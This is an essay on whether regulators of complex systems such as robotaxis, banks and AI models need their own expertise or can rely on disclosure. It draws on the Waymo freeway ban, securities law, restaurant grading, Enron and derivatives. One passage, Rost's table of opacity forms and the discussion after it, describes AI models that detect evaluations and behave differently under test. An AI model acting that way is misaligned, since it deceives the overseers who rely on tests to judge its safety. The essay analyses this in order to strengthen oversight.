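# Overseeing Complex Systems: Must Regulators Understand Them, or Is Disclosure Enough?

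## What a regulator of a complex system has to know

Public regulators decide whether banks, aircraft, drugs and, more recently, AI systems are safe enough to operate. The firms that build and run these systems nearly always know them better than the regulators do. Lawmakers can address that gap through disclosure or by giving the regulator expert comprehension. Disclosure is information that a firm gives to the public or a regulator, whether or not it is required to. Expert comprehension is the regulator's own ability to judge how a system behaves and whether the firm's evidence about it is sound. How well either approach works depends on what the regulator has to know to decide.

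On 5 November 2026, three driverless cars run by the robotaxi company Waymo drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 in California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from freeways. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the order stands until Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action.

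Some official will have to say whether Waymo has fixed the problem that got its cars banned from California freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company paused freeway rides in May over the same problem, told federal regulators in a June recall filing that its cars had entered closed work zones more than twelve times, and resumed later in the year. That fix did not hold, so the DMV has good reason not to take the company's word for the next one. Yet Waymo wrote the software, keeps the driving logs and runs most of the tests. Waymo also says its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That figure may well be right, but an average over all driverless miles is a poor guide to how the cars treat a closed lane with workers in it.

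### Information asymmetry

A firm knows more than its regulator about the system being judged, which economists call an information asymmetry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists what AI developers know and outsiders usually do not, including their training data, the safety problems that came up during development and the results of internal tests. There are legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy, such as intellectual property and security. The report distinguishes this problem from gaps in the science, where even the developers do not know the answer.

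A regulator needs expertise as well as documents. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven sources of asymmetry between AI companies and those who seek evidence from them. These include access to the model, design documents and logs of the system's behaviour after release, but also expertise, computing power and engineering tools, which get less attention. Someone without expertise cannot frame a precise request for records or rebut a technical claim that a court might otherwise believe. A regulator has more power than a litigant to demand evidence, but it still has to know what evidence to ask for.

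A firm's knowledge of its own system can also be limited. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) examines regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under an authority's supervision. It reports that companies expert at building AI may lack the skill or money to assess their own systems beyond basic performance measures. Even if a firm discloses everything it knows, the regulator may therefore still lack the information it needs.

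Opacity is anything that keeps a regulator from knowing how a system works or how it will behave. A system can be opaque because its details are secret, because it is very large, or because nobody has explained its mechanisms. Disclosure removes the secrecy but does little about the other two causes.

### Complex systems

A complex socio-technical system consists of machines, people, organisations and rules that interact, and nobody can work out its behaviour from any one part. The idea owes much to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in nuclear plants and other hazardous industries. He traced many of them to small failures that combined in ways neither designers nor operators had foreseen. A robotaxi on a freeway is part of such a system. Its software has to cope with a road crew's cones and a patrol officer's manoeuvres, under permit conditions written before either situation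 arose.

Judge and Elahi, in *Regulation fit-for-complexity*, use the term "emergence" for behaviour that arises from interactions among actors who keep adjusting to one another. Their example is a lightning strike that set off a power cut in Britain in August 2019. The transmission network's technical response worked as intended, and it left more than a million customers without power for about 45 minutes. Most services recovered quickly, but on the railways the outage tripped the control systems of 60 commuter trains, half of which needed a technician to restart them on site. Crews evacuated 23 trains, operators cancelled 371 services, and overcrowding closed major London stations for several hours on a Friday evening.

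An inspector who knew the transmission network perfectly would have found that its response had gone to plan. But the inspector also needed to know how one kind of train reacts to an outage, and only people in a different industry had that knowledge.

New systems are even harder to understand because their failures have had less time to appear. Perrow wrote that nuclear plants had not yet had "enough time to express themselves", and Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, applies the remark to today's general-purpose AI.

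### Two meanings of systemic risk

Systemic risk, in its broadest sense, is the risk that a failure spreads and harms a whole system, including people who had no dealings with the source of the failure. Two narrower meanings matter for regulation, and they do not cover exactly the same risks.

The best-known financial definition of systemic risk is in *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), which the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board wrote for the G20 governments after the financial crisis. It defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption to financial services that is caused by damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously hurt the real economy, meaning production and trade outside finance. If asset prices collapse and households cut their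 spending because they feel poorer, the event does not count, even if the economy suffers badly. It does count if the same collapse weakens banks until they lend less. The EU regulation on financial oversight (available on EUR-Lex) similarly refers to disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the real economy and the internal market.

The definition rests on the economist's idea of a negative externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. Each bank manages its own balance of risk and return, and has little reason to weigh what its failure would do to everyone else. To find the institutions whose failure would do the most damage, the IMF, BIS and FSB proposed looking at their size, their links with the rest of the system, and whether others could step in to provide the same service. They argued that importance comes in degrees and changes with the state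 of the economy, so they drew no sharp line between systemic and harmless institutions. Assessing importance, in their view, takes detailed knowledge of how the financial system functions and a good deal of judgement. They also worried that firms would learn to game very specific criteria.

The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense. Article 3(65), as quoted in the European Commission's *Article 3*, ties the term to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced such models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be able to "be propagated at scale across the value chain", the chain of businesses that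 build products and services on top of a model.

The financial definition of systemic risk specifies how harm spreads, from damaged institutions through disrupted services to the real economy. The AI Act lists what might be harmed without specifying how. A model that works exactly as its developer intended can therefore pose a systemic risk under the Act if its capabilities let enough people do enough harm, whereas under the financial definition some part of the financial system has to fail. Carey draws the line differently, between failures internal to finance and risks that also come from AI's contact with society. That distinction is a little too neat, because the 2009 guidance expressly includes shocks that start outside the financial system.

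The two also disagree about degrees of risk. The AI Act divides general-purpose models into those with systemic risk and those without, and presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Carey objects that a model below that threshold could still do great harm once someone builds it into critical infrastructure. The objection is fair, though a numerical threshold is useful because officials can apply it without first determining what a model might do.

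On either meaning, the people at risk include many who never chose the product and cannot protect themselves by choosing another. No single firm holds all the relevant facts, so somebody has to combine them. In 2009, for example, the financial authorities lacked data on what institutions in different countries owed one another, which no bank could have supplied from its own books.

### Two idealised regulators

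A pure disclosure regulator, which is simpler than any real agency, compels firms to publish information and leaves investors, customers, journalists, researchers and competitors to judge it. Its staff need to know what to ask for and whether the firm has filed it, but not whether the product is safe. They may never need to know that if the right readers have the right means of responding.

An examining regulator relies on the judgment of its staff. They, or agents they appoint, read what firms submit and also inspect, test or question for themselves. This lets them verify a firm's claims against evidence the firm did not select. They can also look at material too sensitive to publish. But the quality of the regulator's work depends on its staff, and people who spend their careers alongside an industry may come to serve it or see things its way, a problem known as regulatory capture.

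American rules for driverless cars roughly illustrate both approaches, regulation by disclosure and regulation that requires understanding. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), by the law firm Covington, compares them. For nearly a decade the federal road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has encouraged manufacturers to submit safety self-assessments. It doesn't approve or comment on these documents, and manufacturers have tended to submit high-level descriptions of their products. Because the scheme is voluntary, it is weaker than an ideal disclosure regime, which would make submission compulsory. California's rules, finalised in April 2026, instead require a manufacturer that wants a permit to submit a safety case, a document that explains how the vehicle operates, with supporting evidence in at least 14 areas. The state's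 Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) evaluates the substance of the safety case and may bring in outside technical help. Before allowing commercial deployment, the DMV must find that the manufacturer has tested the vehicle enough to satisfy the department that it poses no "unreasonable risk", a phrase the rules don't define.

Even so, California's examiner relies on disclosure at almost every step. The company writes the safety case. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that manufacturers need only describe how their evidence supports the safety case, not hand over all of it, because the evidence "may be highly technical and voluminous". The department also recognises that no single overarching safety standard for automated driving exists, so each manufacturer sets out the standards and methods it chose. After that, the DMV depends on monthly or quarterly data from the companies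 and on its power to request details of particular incidents. This is probably sensible for an agency that cannot read everything, but it means the company selects what the examiner sees first.

Other parts of the same permit require little understanding from the regulator. Before driverless commercial service, a light vehicle must cover at least 100,000 test miles and a heavy one at least a million, totals that anyone can check. Regulations commonly combine requirements of both kinds. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable models must document them and assess their risks, and the European Commission can also evaluate a model itself.

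### Information, interpretation, action

"The regulator didn't know" can describe three failures. The information may never have left the firm. It may have left, but nobody outside could interpret it. Or somebody understood it, but nobody acted on it. Each failure needs its own remedy, and people who propose more disclosure or more experts often have only one failure in mind.

When companies use AI models only in-house, regulators cannot independently discover which models exist, what they can do or how the company uses them, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). The paper adds that whether a law applies to a developer may depend on facts such as computing power and capabilities, which the regulator has no authority to demand until it has established that the law applies. Outside researchers do not reliably supply this information. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*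 (2026) cites earlier studies which found that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that people who probe a model without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats.

A regulator can have plenty of information and still fail to interpret it. California used to make companies that tested driverless cars report every time the autonomous mode switched off. Those reports lumped routine and precautionary interventions together with real malfunctions and gave no meaningful insight into safety, so the California DMV has now replaced them with reports of failures that stop the system from driving reliably. Regulators may also lack the expertise to interpret what they receive. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* reports that the national authorities supervising AI under the EU's AI Act have limited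 technical expertise in assessing it, or none, depending on the country. Firms can exploit this weakness, and a rule that only requires more disclosure would make that easier. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) uses the term "information capture" for cases in which regulated parties gain control over decisions through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit.

A regulator must also be able to act on what it learns. No permit or other regulatory filing depends on the federal self-assessments for driverless cars, so a reader who spotted an alarming gap in one would have no decision to influence. The DMV, by contrast, can restrict or revoke a permit, and it restricted Waymo's within a week of the incursion on Route 101. It also had information to work with, including the recall report and a widely shared video of the car on Interstate 280. The remaining question is whether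 anyone at the department, or anyone it hires, can interpret that information well enough to tell a repair that works from one that will fail like the last. The DMV has set no date for deciding.

A robotaxi passenger needs calibrated trust, which means relying on the system as much as its reliability for the task warrants. The official who oversees the robotaxi needs oversight scepticism, which means treating a safety claim as unproven until it has survived an informed attempt to refute it.

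## When disclosure is enough

American securities law is the best-known disclosure regime. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that wants to sell shares or bonds to the public must file a detailed account of its business, finances, managers and risks, and give buyers a prospectus. Buyers can sue if the filing misstates or omits a material fact. Federal officials check the filing and can hold it up if it is incomplete or misleading. They don't judge whether the investment is good, so a company may sell shares in a business that is likely to fail as long as it discloses the facts that make failure likely. The Act also makes it unlawful to tell a buyer that officials have judged the investment to be good.

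Many American states had already taken a different approach, known as merit review, which requires officials who can judge a business. In 1911 Kansas gave its banking commissioner the power to keep an offering out of the state if he thought its terms unfair or its prospects too poor, and other states followed. In December 1980, Massachusetts officials barred the sale of Apple's first public share offering in the state because they thought it too risky for residents. That mistake alone doesn't show that merit review failed, because the same officials also kept out worthless offerings that have since been forgotten. But when an official wrongly blocks an offering, every investor in the state loses the chance to buy it, whereas an investor who misjudges a prospectus loses only their own money. In 1996 Congress ended merit review for securities listed on the main national exchanges.

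### The unravelling argument

Economists have a bolder case for disclosure. They argue that sellers will voluntarily reveal even bad news. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) both made this argument.

Suppose that product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that each point is worth a dollar to buyers. Sellers know the quality of their own products and may stay silent but may not lie. If buyers learn nothing from silence, they will pay a silent seller $50, the average. A seller whose product rates 80 would lose $30 by staying silent and so discloses, as does everyone else above 50. The remaining silent sellers have products rated from 0 to 50, and once buyers realise this, they will pay only $25. Sellers between 25 and 50 then have a reason to disclose. The price buyers will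 pay a silent seller drops to $12.50, then to $6.25, and keeps falling.

In general, if every seller below some quality *t* stays silent, buyers will pay *t*/2 for a silent seller's product. A seller just below *t* could get almost twice that by disclosing. The process therefore stops only when *t* reaches zero and buyers assume that a silent seller's product is of the lowest quality.

Disclosure can be enough even when sellers don't compete. Grossman imagines a monopolist selling boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. He chose a seller with no competitors or repeat customers because such a seller has the most to gain from misleading buyers.

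Milgrom applies the idea to any contest in which an interested party chooses what a decision-maker sees, and one of his examples is a regulated firm and its regulator. His decision-maker adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that whatever the firm withholds is very unfavourable, so the firm's best response is to disclose everything. This scepticism is easier than the kind a real regulator needs, because Milgrom's decision-maker can check every claim for free and only has to be suspicious of what the firm leaves out.

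If unravelling works, a law against lying is enough, and the Securities Act's disclosure requirements add nothing. Compulsory disclosure is most useful where unravelling partly fails, so that some firms would otherwise keep quiet, but readers could still make good use of what those firms would hide.

### Five conditions

Unravelling depends on five conditions, and changing the assumptions of the example shows what happens without them.

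Buyers must be able to verify what sellers tell them. If they can't, every seller claims 100, and buyers learn nothing and go back to paying $50 for everything. Buyers must also be able to tell whether a seller is holding something back. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and Milgrom's can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Suppose instead that half of all sellers have never measured their product's quality. Buyers can't distinguish these sellers from those who are hiding bad news. The price of a product whose seller says nothing settles at about $41, and sellers who know that their quality is below 41 stay silent. Worse, a firm that suspects its product is dangerous has a reason not to test it. A rule that requires firms to test and publish the results prevents them from using ignorance as an excuse for silence.

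A guarantee can sometimes replace verification. Grossman points out that a buyer may be unable to check how well a car is built but can easily see when it breaks down. A full warranty against breakdowns therefore gives buyers the assurance they need, and they will be suspicious of a seller who offers less.

Disclosure must also be cheap. If it costs $10, a seller whose quality is 20 nets $10 by disclosing and gets $10 by staying silent, so every seller below 20 stays silent. The range of quality that goes undisclosed is twice the cost, until the cost is so high that nobody discloses.

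Disclosure is enough only if readers can understand what is disclosed. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who has made an important contribution to the study of ulcers. A patient choosing between doctors would value that information, but explaining it might take four years of medical school. The doctor could instead say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is easy to understand but almost impossible to check. Milgrom shows that when a buyer can absorb only a few of the facts a seller holds, the seller reports the most favourable ones. If a firm has run twenty safety tests and the reader can take in three, the firm will report the best three. A sceptical reader can infer that the other seventeen results were no better than the worst of those three, but not whether they were adequate.

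Even readers who understand every disclosure may fail to draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game in which one player could disclose or withhold private information and another had to respond. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Even a minority of credulous buyers can make silence profitable. In the numerical example, if a quarter of buyers always value a silent seller's product at $50, and the price is the average of what all buyers would pay, then every seller whose product is worth less than $20 stays silent and collects $20.

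For disclosure to be enough, readers must be able to act on what they learn. A bad seller loses money from disclosure only if buyers can pay less or go elsewhere, and a patient with only one hospital within reach can do neither. Readers must also be the ones who bear the harm, because buyers reduce what they will pay only by the harm they expect to suffer themselves.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

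Restaurant hygiene grading comes close to meeting all five conditions. A card in the window costs very little, and anyone can read a letter grade. Diners can go to another restaurant, and they are the ones who fall ill if they choose badly. A public inspector has already verified the restaurant's hygiene, so this famous example of disclosure also depends on a regulator's examination.

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. The county already inspected restaurants, and a month later it voted to make them display the grade from their latest health inspection. The rule took effect on 16 January 1998. Cities within the county could decide whether to make display compulsory, and most did within the year.

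*The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, by Jin and Leslie (2003), became the leading evidence that disclosure works. They found that publishing restaurants' hygiene grades raised inspection scores by about 5 per cent. Before the change, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score, but afterwards an A brought in about 5 per cent more than a B. Higher scores could have meant that inspectors had become more lenient, so they also looked at hospital admissions.

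Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and food-borne illness with other digestive disorders, which cleaner restaurants should not affect. In 1998, hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 13.3 per cent in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2 per cent elsewhere in the state. Admissions for other digestive disorders in Los Angeles rose by 2.9 per cent. Jin and Leslie estimated from a regression on the monthly figures that compulsory restaurant hygiene grades had cut admissions for food-borne illness by 20 per cent.

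Sixteen years later, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the hospital result did not hold. By then nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide had adopted restaurant grading, and officials or commentators had cited the illness finding in 61 per cent of the policy debates the researchers identified. The researchers had believed the finding themselves, and came across the problem while designing a randomised trial of grading in Seattle and King County.

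Jin and Leslie's hospital data ran from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended the series to cover 1983 to 2009 and added the cases of food-borne illness that Californian doctors and laboratories must report. The longer record showed a huge salmonella outbreak across Southern California, which peaked in about 1994 and which investigators linked mainly to a single egg ranch. Cases were already falling throughout the region when Los Angeles introduced restaurant grades. In Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, the salmonella rate fell by 41 per cent in 1998, compared with 20 per cent in Los Angeles. Northern California had largely escaped the outbreak, so comparing Los Angeles with the whole state made the end of the outbreak look like an effect of the grades.

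To test this, Ho and colleagues ran the original model as though the rest of Southern California had introduced grades in 1998, although it had not. The model estimated a fall of about 24 per cent there for 1995 to 1999, compared with 27 per cent for Los Angeles.

Ho and colleagues also found a fault in the model. It allowed food-borne illness and other digestive disorders to follow separate trends in Los Angeles but forced them to share one trend everywhere else, although one was falling and the other rising. When they corrected this and used the rest of Southern California for comparison, the effect disappeared. If they kept the statewide comparison and the original list of diseases, the corrected model still showed a fall of roughly 18 per cent under compulsory grading. That fall was no longer statistically significant once they added campylobacter, a common food-borne bacterium that the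 original study had left out.

Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their original conclusion in a reply also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They found a marked decline in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but no significant decline relative to the rest of Southern California. One explanation they offered is that the grades also benefited neighbouring counties.

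Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) have the stronger case in this exchange. They argue in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that spillovers on this scale are hard to believe. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and admissions had been falling since 1994. The supposed effect also appears at full strength across the region in the first quarter of 1998, when inspectors could not yet have graded most of the more than 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles. If the grades did affect neighbouring counties, the original study's method would still fail, because it treated those counties as unaffected. Handan-Nader and Ho also quote Jin and Leslie's concession that results from the corrected model are "more trustworthy".

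The grades may still have improved health. Los Angeles had only 309 to 431 admissions for food-borne illness a year in the original data, and outbreaks make the numbers vary so much that even a real 20 per cent fall would be hard to detect. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, so diners may well have responded to the grades. But without the hospital result, it is again unclear how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens rather than more lenient inspectors.

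### Readers who don't read

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in an article, *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), and a book, *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), that mandated disclosure fails almost everywhere. For a disclosure rule to work, lawmakers have to choose the right facts, firms have to present them well, and ordinary people have to read them, understand them and use them to decide. They argue that people rarely manage their part and mostly don't want to. A single form may be too long to read, and even if each one were short, nobody could get through all the forms about mortgages, medical treatment, insurance and software. Simplifying the forms doesn't help much, in their view, because the choices themselves are still complicated. Lawmakers keep passing such rules because the rules cost the government little and few people object to them.

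According to Ho and colleagues, even these critics once called the Los Angeles grades an "emblem of simplification", though they later expressed doubts about the illness figure. Evidence from other fields is mixed. Ho and colleagues cite one study in which report cards on nursing homes led patients to choose better homes, but only to a very small extent. In another, report cards on heart surgery left patients worse off overall because they changed which patients hospitals chose to operate on. This failure differs from the kind Ben-Shahar and Schneider emphasise, because the hospitals understood the report cards and found it easier to improve their figures by avoiding difficult patients than by improving their surgery.

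The usual reply is that most people don't have to read disclosures if specialists do. Few people who buy shares open a prospectus, but analysts and fund managers do, and their trades move the price that everyone else pays. This partly protects investors who have read nothing. In *Fudging the nudge*, an earlier study of restaurant grading, Ho makes a related case for publishing detailed inspection data. Intermediaries can use the data to examine how well a food safety programme works and to explain the results to consumers more persuasively.

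An experiment in San Francisco, described in *Digitizing Disclosure*, supports this. Researchers worked with the city and the restaurant review site Yelp. When Yelp began to show the city's hygiene scores, purchase intentions for restaurants with low scores fell by 12 per cent relative to the others. A prominent alert on the pages of the lowest-scoring restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9 per cent, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get a second one. The same official information had more effect once an intermediary put it where people were already looking. The study measured purchase intentions and inspection results, not illness.

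Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is therefore strongest where each person has to read and decide alone, and weakest in a market where informed traders set a common price. Even there, the specialists must be able to understand what they read, and buyers of complex mortgage securities before 2008 often could not. The specialists must also be paid by someone. An investment fund pays analysts because spotting an overpriced share makes or saves it money, but it gains much less from spotting a danger to people who own no shares.

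### When the harm falls on other people

Disclosure is enough only when the people who read it bear the harm, and much of the harm from systemic risk falls on others. Suppose a firm could make its product safer for an extra $500 per unit, which would prevent $2,000 of expected harm, only $200 of it to the buyer. Even if the firm discloses everything and the buyer understands it all, the buyer will pay only $200 more for the safer version. The firm would lose $300 per unit by making the change, so it makes the dangerous version, and society forgoes a net benefit of $1,500 per unit.

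Likewise, a robotaxi passenger may reasonably ignore a disclosure that the cars sometimes enter closed work zones. The road crews at risk aren't acting as customers, so they can't reduce the company's revenue by refusing to ride.

In banking, disclosure can even make a bank less safe. Shareholders may like a bank that borrows heavily, since they keep the profits in good years and can lose no more than their investment in bad ones. Depositors whose money the government insures have little reason to read the bank's accounts. Uninsured depositors do, but their sensible response to bad news is to withdraw their money before others do. If enough of them withdraw, the bank fails and the alarm may spread to other banks.

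A law that made firms pay for harm to outsiders would restore some of the incentive. It would work like Grossman's warranty, except that the firm would pay the victims instead of the buyer. But a firm can pay only what it has, so its owners lose nothing more from damage beyond what the firm is worth. A large bank's failure can cost the economy many times that amount.

Residents, journalists and campaigners who are not party to the sale can still use what a firm discloses to embarrass it, sue it or lobby for a new law. Unless embarrassment alone is enough, they need a court, legislature or regulator to act, and that body then has to judge the firm's evidence for itself.

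## When full disclosure still leaves a regulator ignorant

A regulator can demand far more than a firm would tell its customers, including trade secrets and raw test results. Whether this helps the regulator understand the system depends on why the system is opaque.

### Kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, distinguished three forms of opacity in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016). Companies and governments may keep an algorithm secret. People may see the code but lack the training to read it. Opacity may also come from machine learning itself, in which a program derives its own rules from large amounts of data, and those rules are unlike a person's reasoning. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) calls this last form "intrinsic" because it comes from a mismatch between how people and algorithms understand the world.

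One of Burrell's examples is a simple spam filter that had learned a weight for each word in its vocabulary. The words that counted most heavily towards spam included "our", "click" and "guarantee". Anyone can read such a list, but the filter adds up the weights of all the words in an email, so no single weight explains why a particular message went to the spam folder. Publication removes secrecy, and a regulator can overcome technical illiteracy by hiring people who read code, but neither does much to explain the spam filter's decisions, let alone those of a language model with billions of weights.

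In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) extends Burrell's approach from algorithms to the institutions that oversee them. Rost examined six arrangements for governing AI and found a different form of opacity in each.

| Form of opacity | What keeps the overseer ignorant | Rost's example | Does disclosure cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | The owner withholds information that an overseer could understand | COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend | Yes |
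| Complexity | There is too much for the overseer to review | The more than 1,250 AI medical devices on the American market | Partly |
| Regulatory | Standards bodies turn legal terms such as "fairness" into technical specifications, and the meaning shifts on the way | The EU's AI Act | Partly |
| Epistemic | No method exists for verifying the property in question | Proposals to inspect AI as inspectors now check nuclear sites | No |
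| Adversarial | The system detects an evaluation and changes its behaviour | Advanced AI models under test at the UK's AI Security Institute | No |
| Self-referential | The firm sets the standards, runs the tests and interprets the results | AI developers' voluntary safety commitments | No |

Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS in sentencing, with written warnings, although the court could not check its proprietary method. This is the easy case, because COMPAS is an ordinary statistical model, and Rost argues that any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if the owner handed it over. American officials could likewise review any one AI medical device, but they cannot keep up with all of them, especially after staff cuts of about 15 per cent. Setting priorities only determines which devices go unexamined. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes,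 whereas a test of an AI model can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove that the model lacks one.

Rost divides the six forms by whether the governed party adapts to disclosure. A sentencing tool does not change when an auditor reads its formula, so the auditor ends up better informed. A model that detects a test may behave differently during it, and a company that evaluates its own work decides both what outsiders see and how to interpret it. Rost therefore expects that disclosure could still be enough to govern a very capable but passive system, such as a climate model, but not a less capable system that responds strategically.

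This dividing line does not quite fit Rost's own table. Epistemic opacity is on the passive side of the line, where disclosure is supposed to work, but Rost says disclosure cannot cure it. This seems right, since handing over more documents does not create a missing method of measurement. Adaptation is therefore only one reason disclosure fails.

A system does not need to be advanced to adapt. Between 2009 and 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in America with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. The hospitals that avoided difficult patients to improve their report cards were also adapting to disclosure. Rost says that a low-capability AI case of this kind would count against the pattern. Unlike a modern AI model, however, Volkswagen's software was written in code that an engineer could read, so disclosure could have exposed the cheating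 if regulators had obtained the code and known where to look. How well disclosure works therefore depends on whether anyone can read the system's mechanism, as well as on whether the system adapts.

Rost presents the pattern as a hypothesis, and the evidence does not support much more. One person chose the six cases, designed the framework and rated every case. The study also cannot separate the effects of a system's capability from those of its overseers' maturity. America's drug regulator has operated since 1906, whereas the AI developers' commitments date from 2023 and are voluntary. Those commitments were strained or failing on all six of Rost's measures, but weak institutions could explain that just as well as powerful technology.

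### Enron and the limits of description

Rost left financial regulation out of the study, so finance offers a separate test. The American energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. It had moved debts and poor assets off its balance sheet and into some of its roughly 3,000 special-purpose entities, which were legally separate businesses. A footnote in Enron's annual report for 2000 disclosed that the company had done business with partnerships run by one of its senior officers. The footnote gave figures for several of the deals but did not make clear what they meant for Enron.

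Even professional investors struggled to understand what Enron disclosed about its partnerships. James Chanos, who made money by betting against Enron's shares, told Congress in 2002 that his firm had read the footnotes over and over without working out how the partnerships affected Enron's finances. He bet against the company anyway, partly because its accounts showed a return of about 7 per cent on its capital, which was probably less than that capital cost. An investor can act on a suspicion without understanding the partnerships, but a regulator usually has to justify its decision.

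Enron is only partly a case of public information that nobody understood, because its executives also hid important facts. Its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit fraud. Even if Enron had disclosed everything, a two-page summary of each of its 3,000 entities would have run to 6,000 pages, and a reader would still have had to work out how the entities affected one another.

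Henry Hu, a law professor and former official at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gave a more general explanation in *Too Complex to Depict?* (2012). In securities disclosure, the firm acts as an intermediary by describing its own affairs to investors. Hu argued that this fails when those affairs are too complicated for the description to capture, and that a large bank may not understand its own position well enough to describe it accurately. He suggested also giving investors the underlying data so they could analyze it themselves.

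In 2010 the SEC proposed that firms selling securities backed by mortgages and other loans should publish data on every loan, together with a computer program showing how borrowers' payments would reach investors. In 2014 it adopted the data requirement for several types of loan, but not the program requirement. With raw data, readers don't have to rely on someone else's poor description, but they have to work out their own, and some of what they want to know may be impossible for any computer to calculate.

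### Bad assets that no buyer can find

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on other assets. Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) showed in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* that a seller can spread bad assets across derivatives so that no buyer could find them with any feasible amount of computing, even when every contract is public. The proof depends on an assumption about which problems computers can solve.

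Derivatives can in principle protect a buyer who knows less than the seller. A shorter account of the work, also titled *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, gives the example of a bank that owns 100 mortgages. Each pays $1 million, or nothing if the borrower defaults. The bank sells the right to the first $80 million that the mortgages pay and keeps the rest, an arrangement known as a collateralised debt obligation. The bank knows whether the default rate is 10 or 15 per cent, but buyers do not. The higher rate lowers the expected payout on the whole pool by $5 million, but if defaults are independent, it lowers the expected payout on the first $80 million by only about $150,000. Buyers can therefore largely ignore what the bank knows.

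This protection can break down when the bank sells thousands of such contracts, because the bank decides which mortgages go into each one. In the model, mortgages fall into classes, for example by region and credit score. Some classes are "lemons", whose mortgages always default, and only the bank knows which they are. Mortgages in the other classes default half the time, an unrealistic rate that keeps the mathematics simple. If the bank assigns mortgages to contracts at random, those from the lemon classes are spread thinly and do little damage.

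A dishonest bank can instead concentrate the lemons in a few contracts. Suppose a contract rests on 100 mortgages and pays a fixed sum unless more than 60 default. The chance of that many defaults is under 2 per cent with no lemons in the pool and about 46 per cent with 20. The bank rigs a small group of contracts this way and leaves the rest looking ordinary.

To catch the bank, a buyer has to find a group of contracts that draw unusually often on the same few classes. The public list of what each contract contains includes all the information needed, but the buyer does not know which classes or contracts to suspect. With 1,000 classes, there are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 of them. A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every combination and would always catch the bank.

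Many problems that look this hard have a short cut, so the proof depends on the assumption that this one does not. The contracts and classes can be drawn as dots, with a line joining each contract to every class it draws on. The rigged contracts then form a patch with unusually many lines, called a planted dense subgraph, inside a random-looking tangle. Arora and colleagues assume that no efficient algorithm can detect such a patch when it is well hidden. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This assumption is more specialised than the conjecture P ≠ NP, which holds that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Cryptographers have taken the planted dense subgraph assumption seriously enough to propose codes based on it, but if it is false, the result no longer follows.

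A regulator reading the same public list is no better placed than a buyer to detect tampering. In some versions of the model, the regulator could not prove tampering even after the contracts had gone bad, which also makes it hard to establish whether any bank has ever done this. The best-known scandal over badly chosen mortgages involved plain secrecy. In 2010 the SEC alleged that Goldman Sachs had worked with an investor who was betting against a derivative called Abacus to pick especially bad mortgages for it. The buyers did not know how Goldman had made the selection and lost almost $1 billion, which ordinary disclosure might well have prevented.

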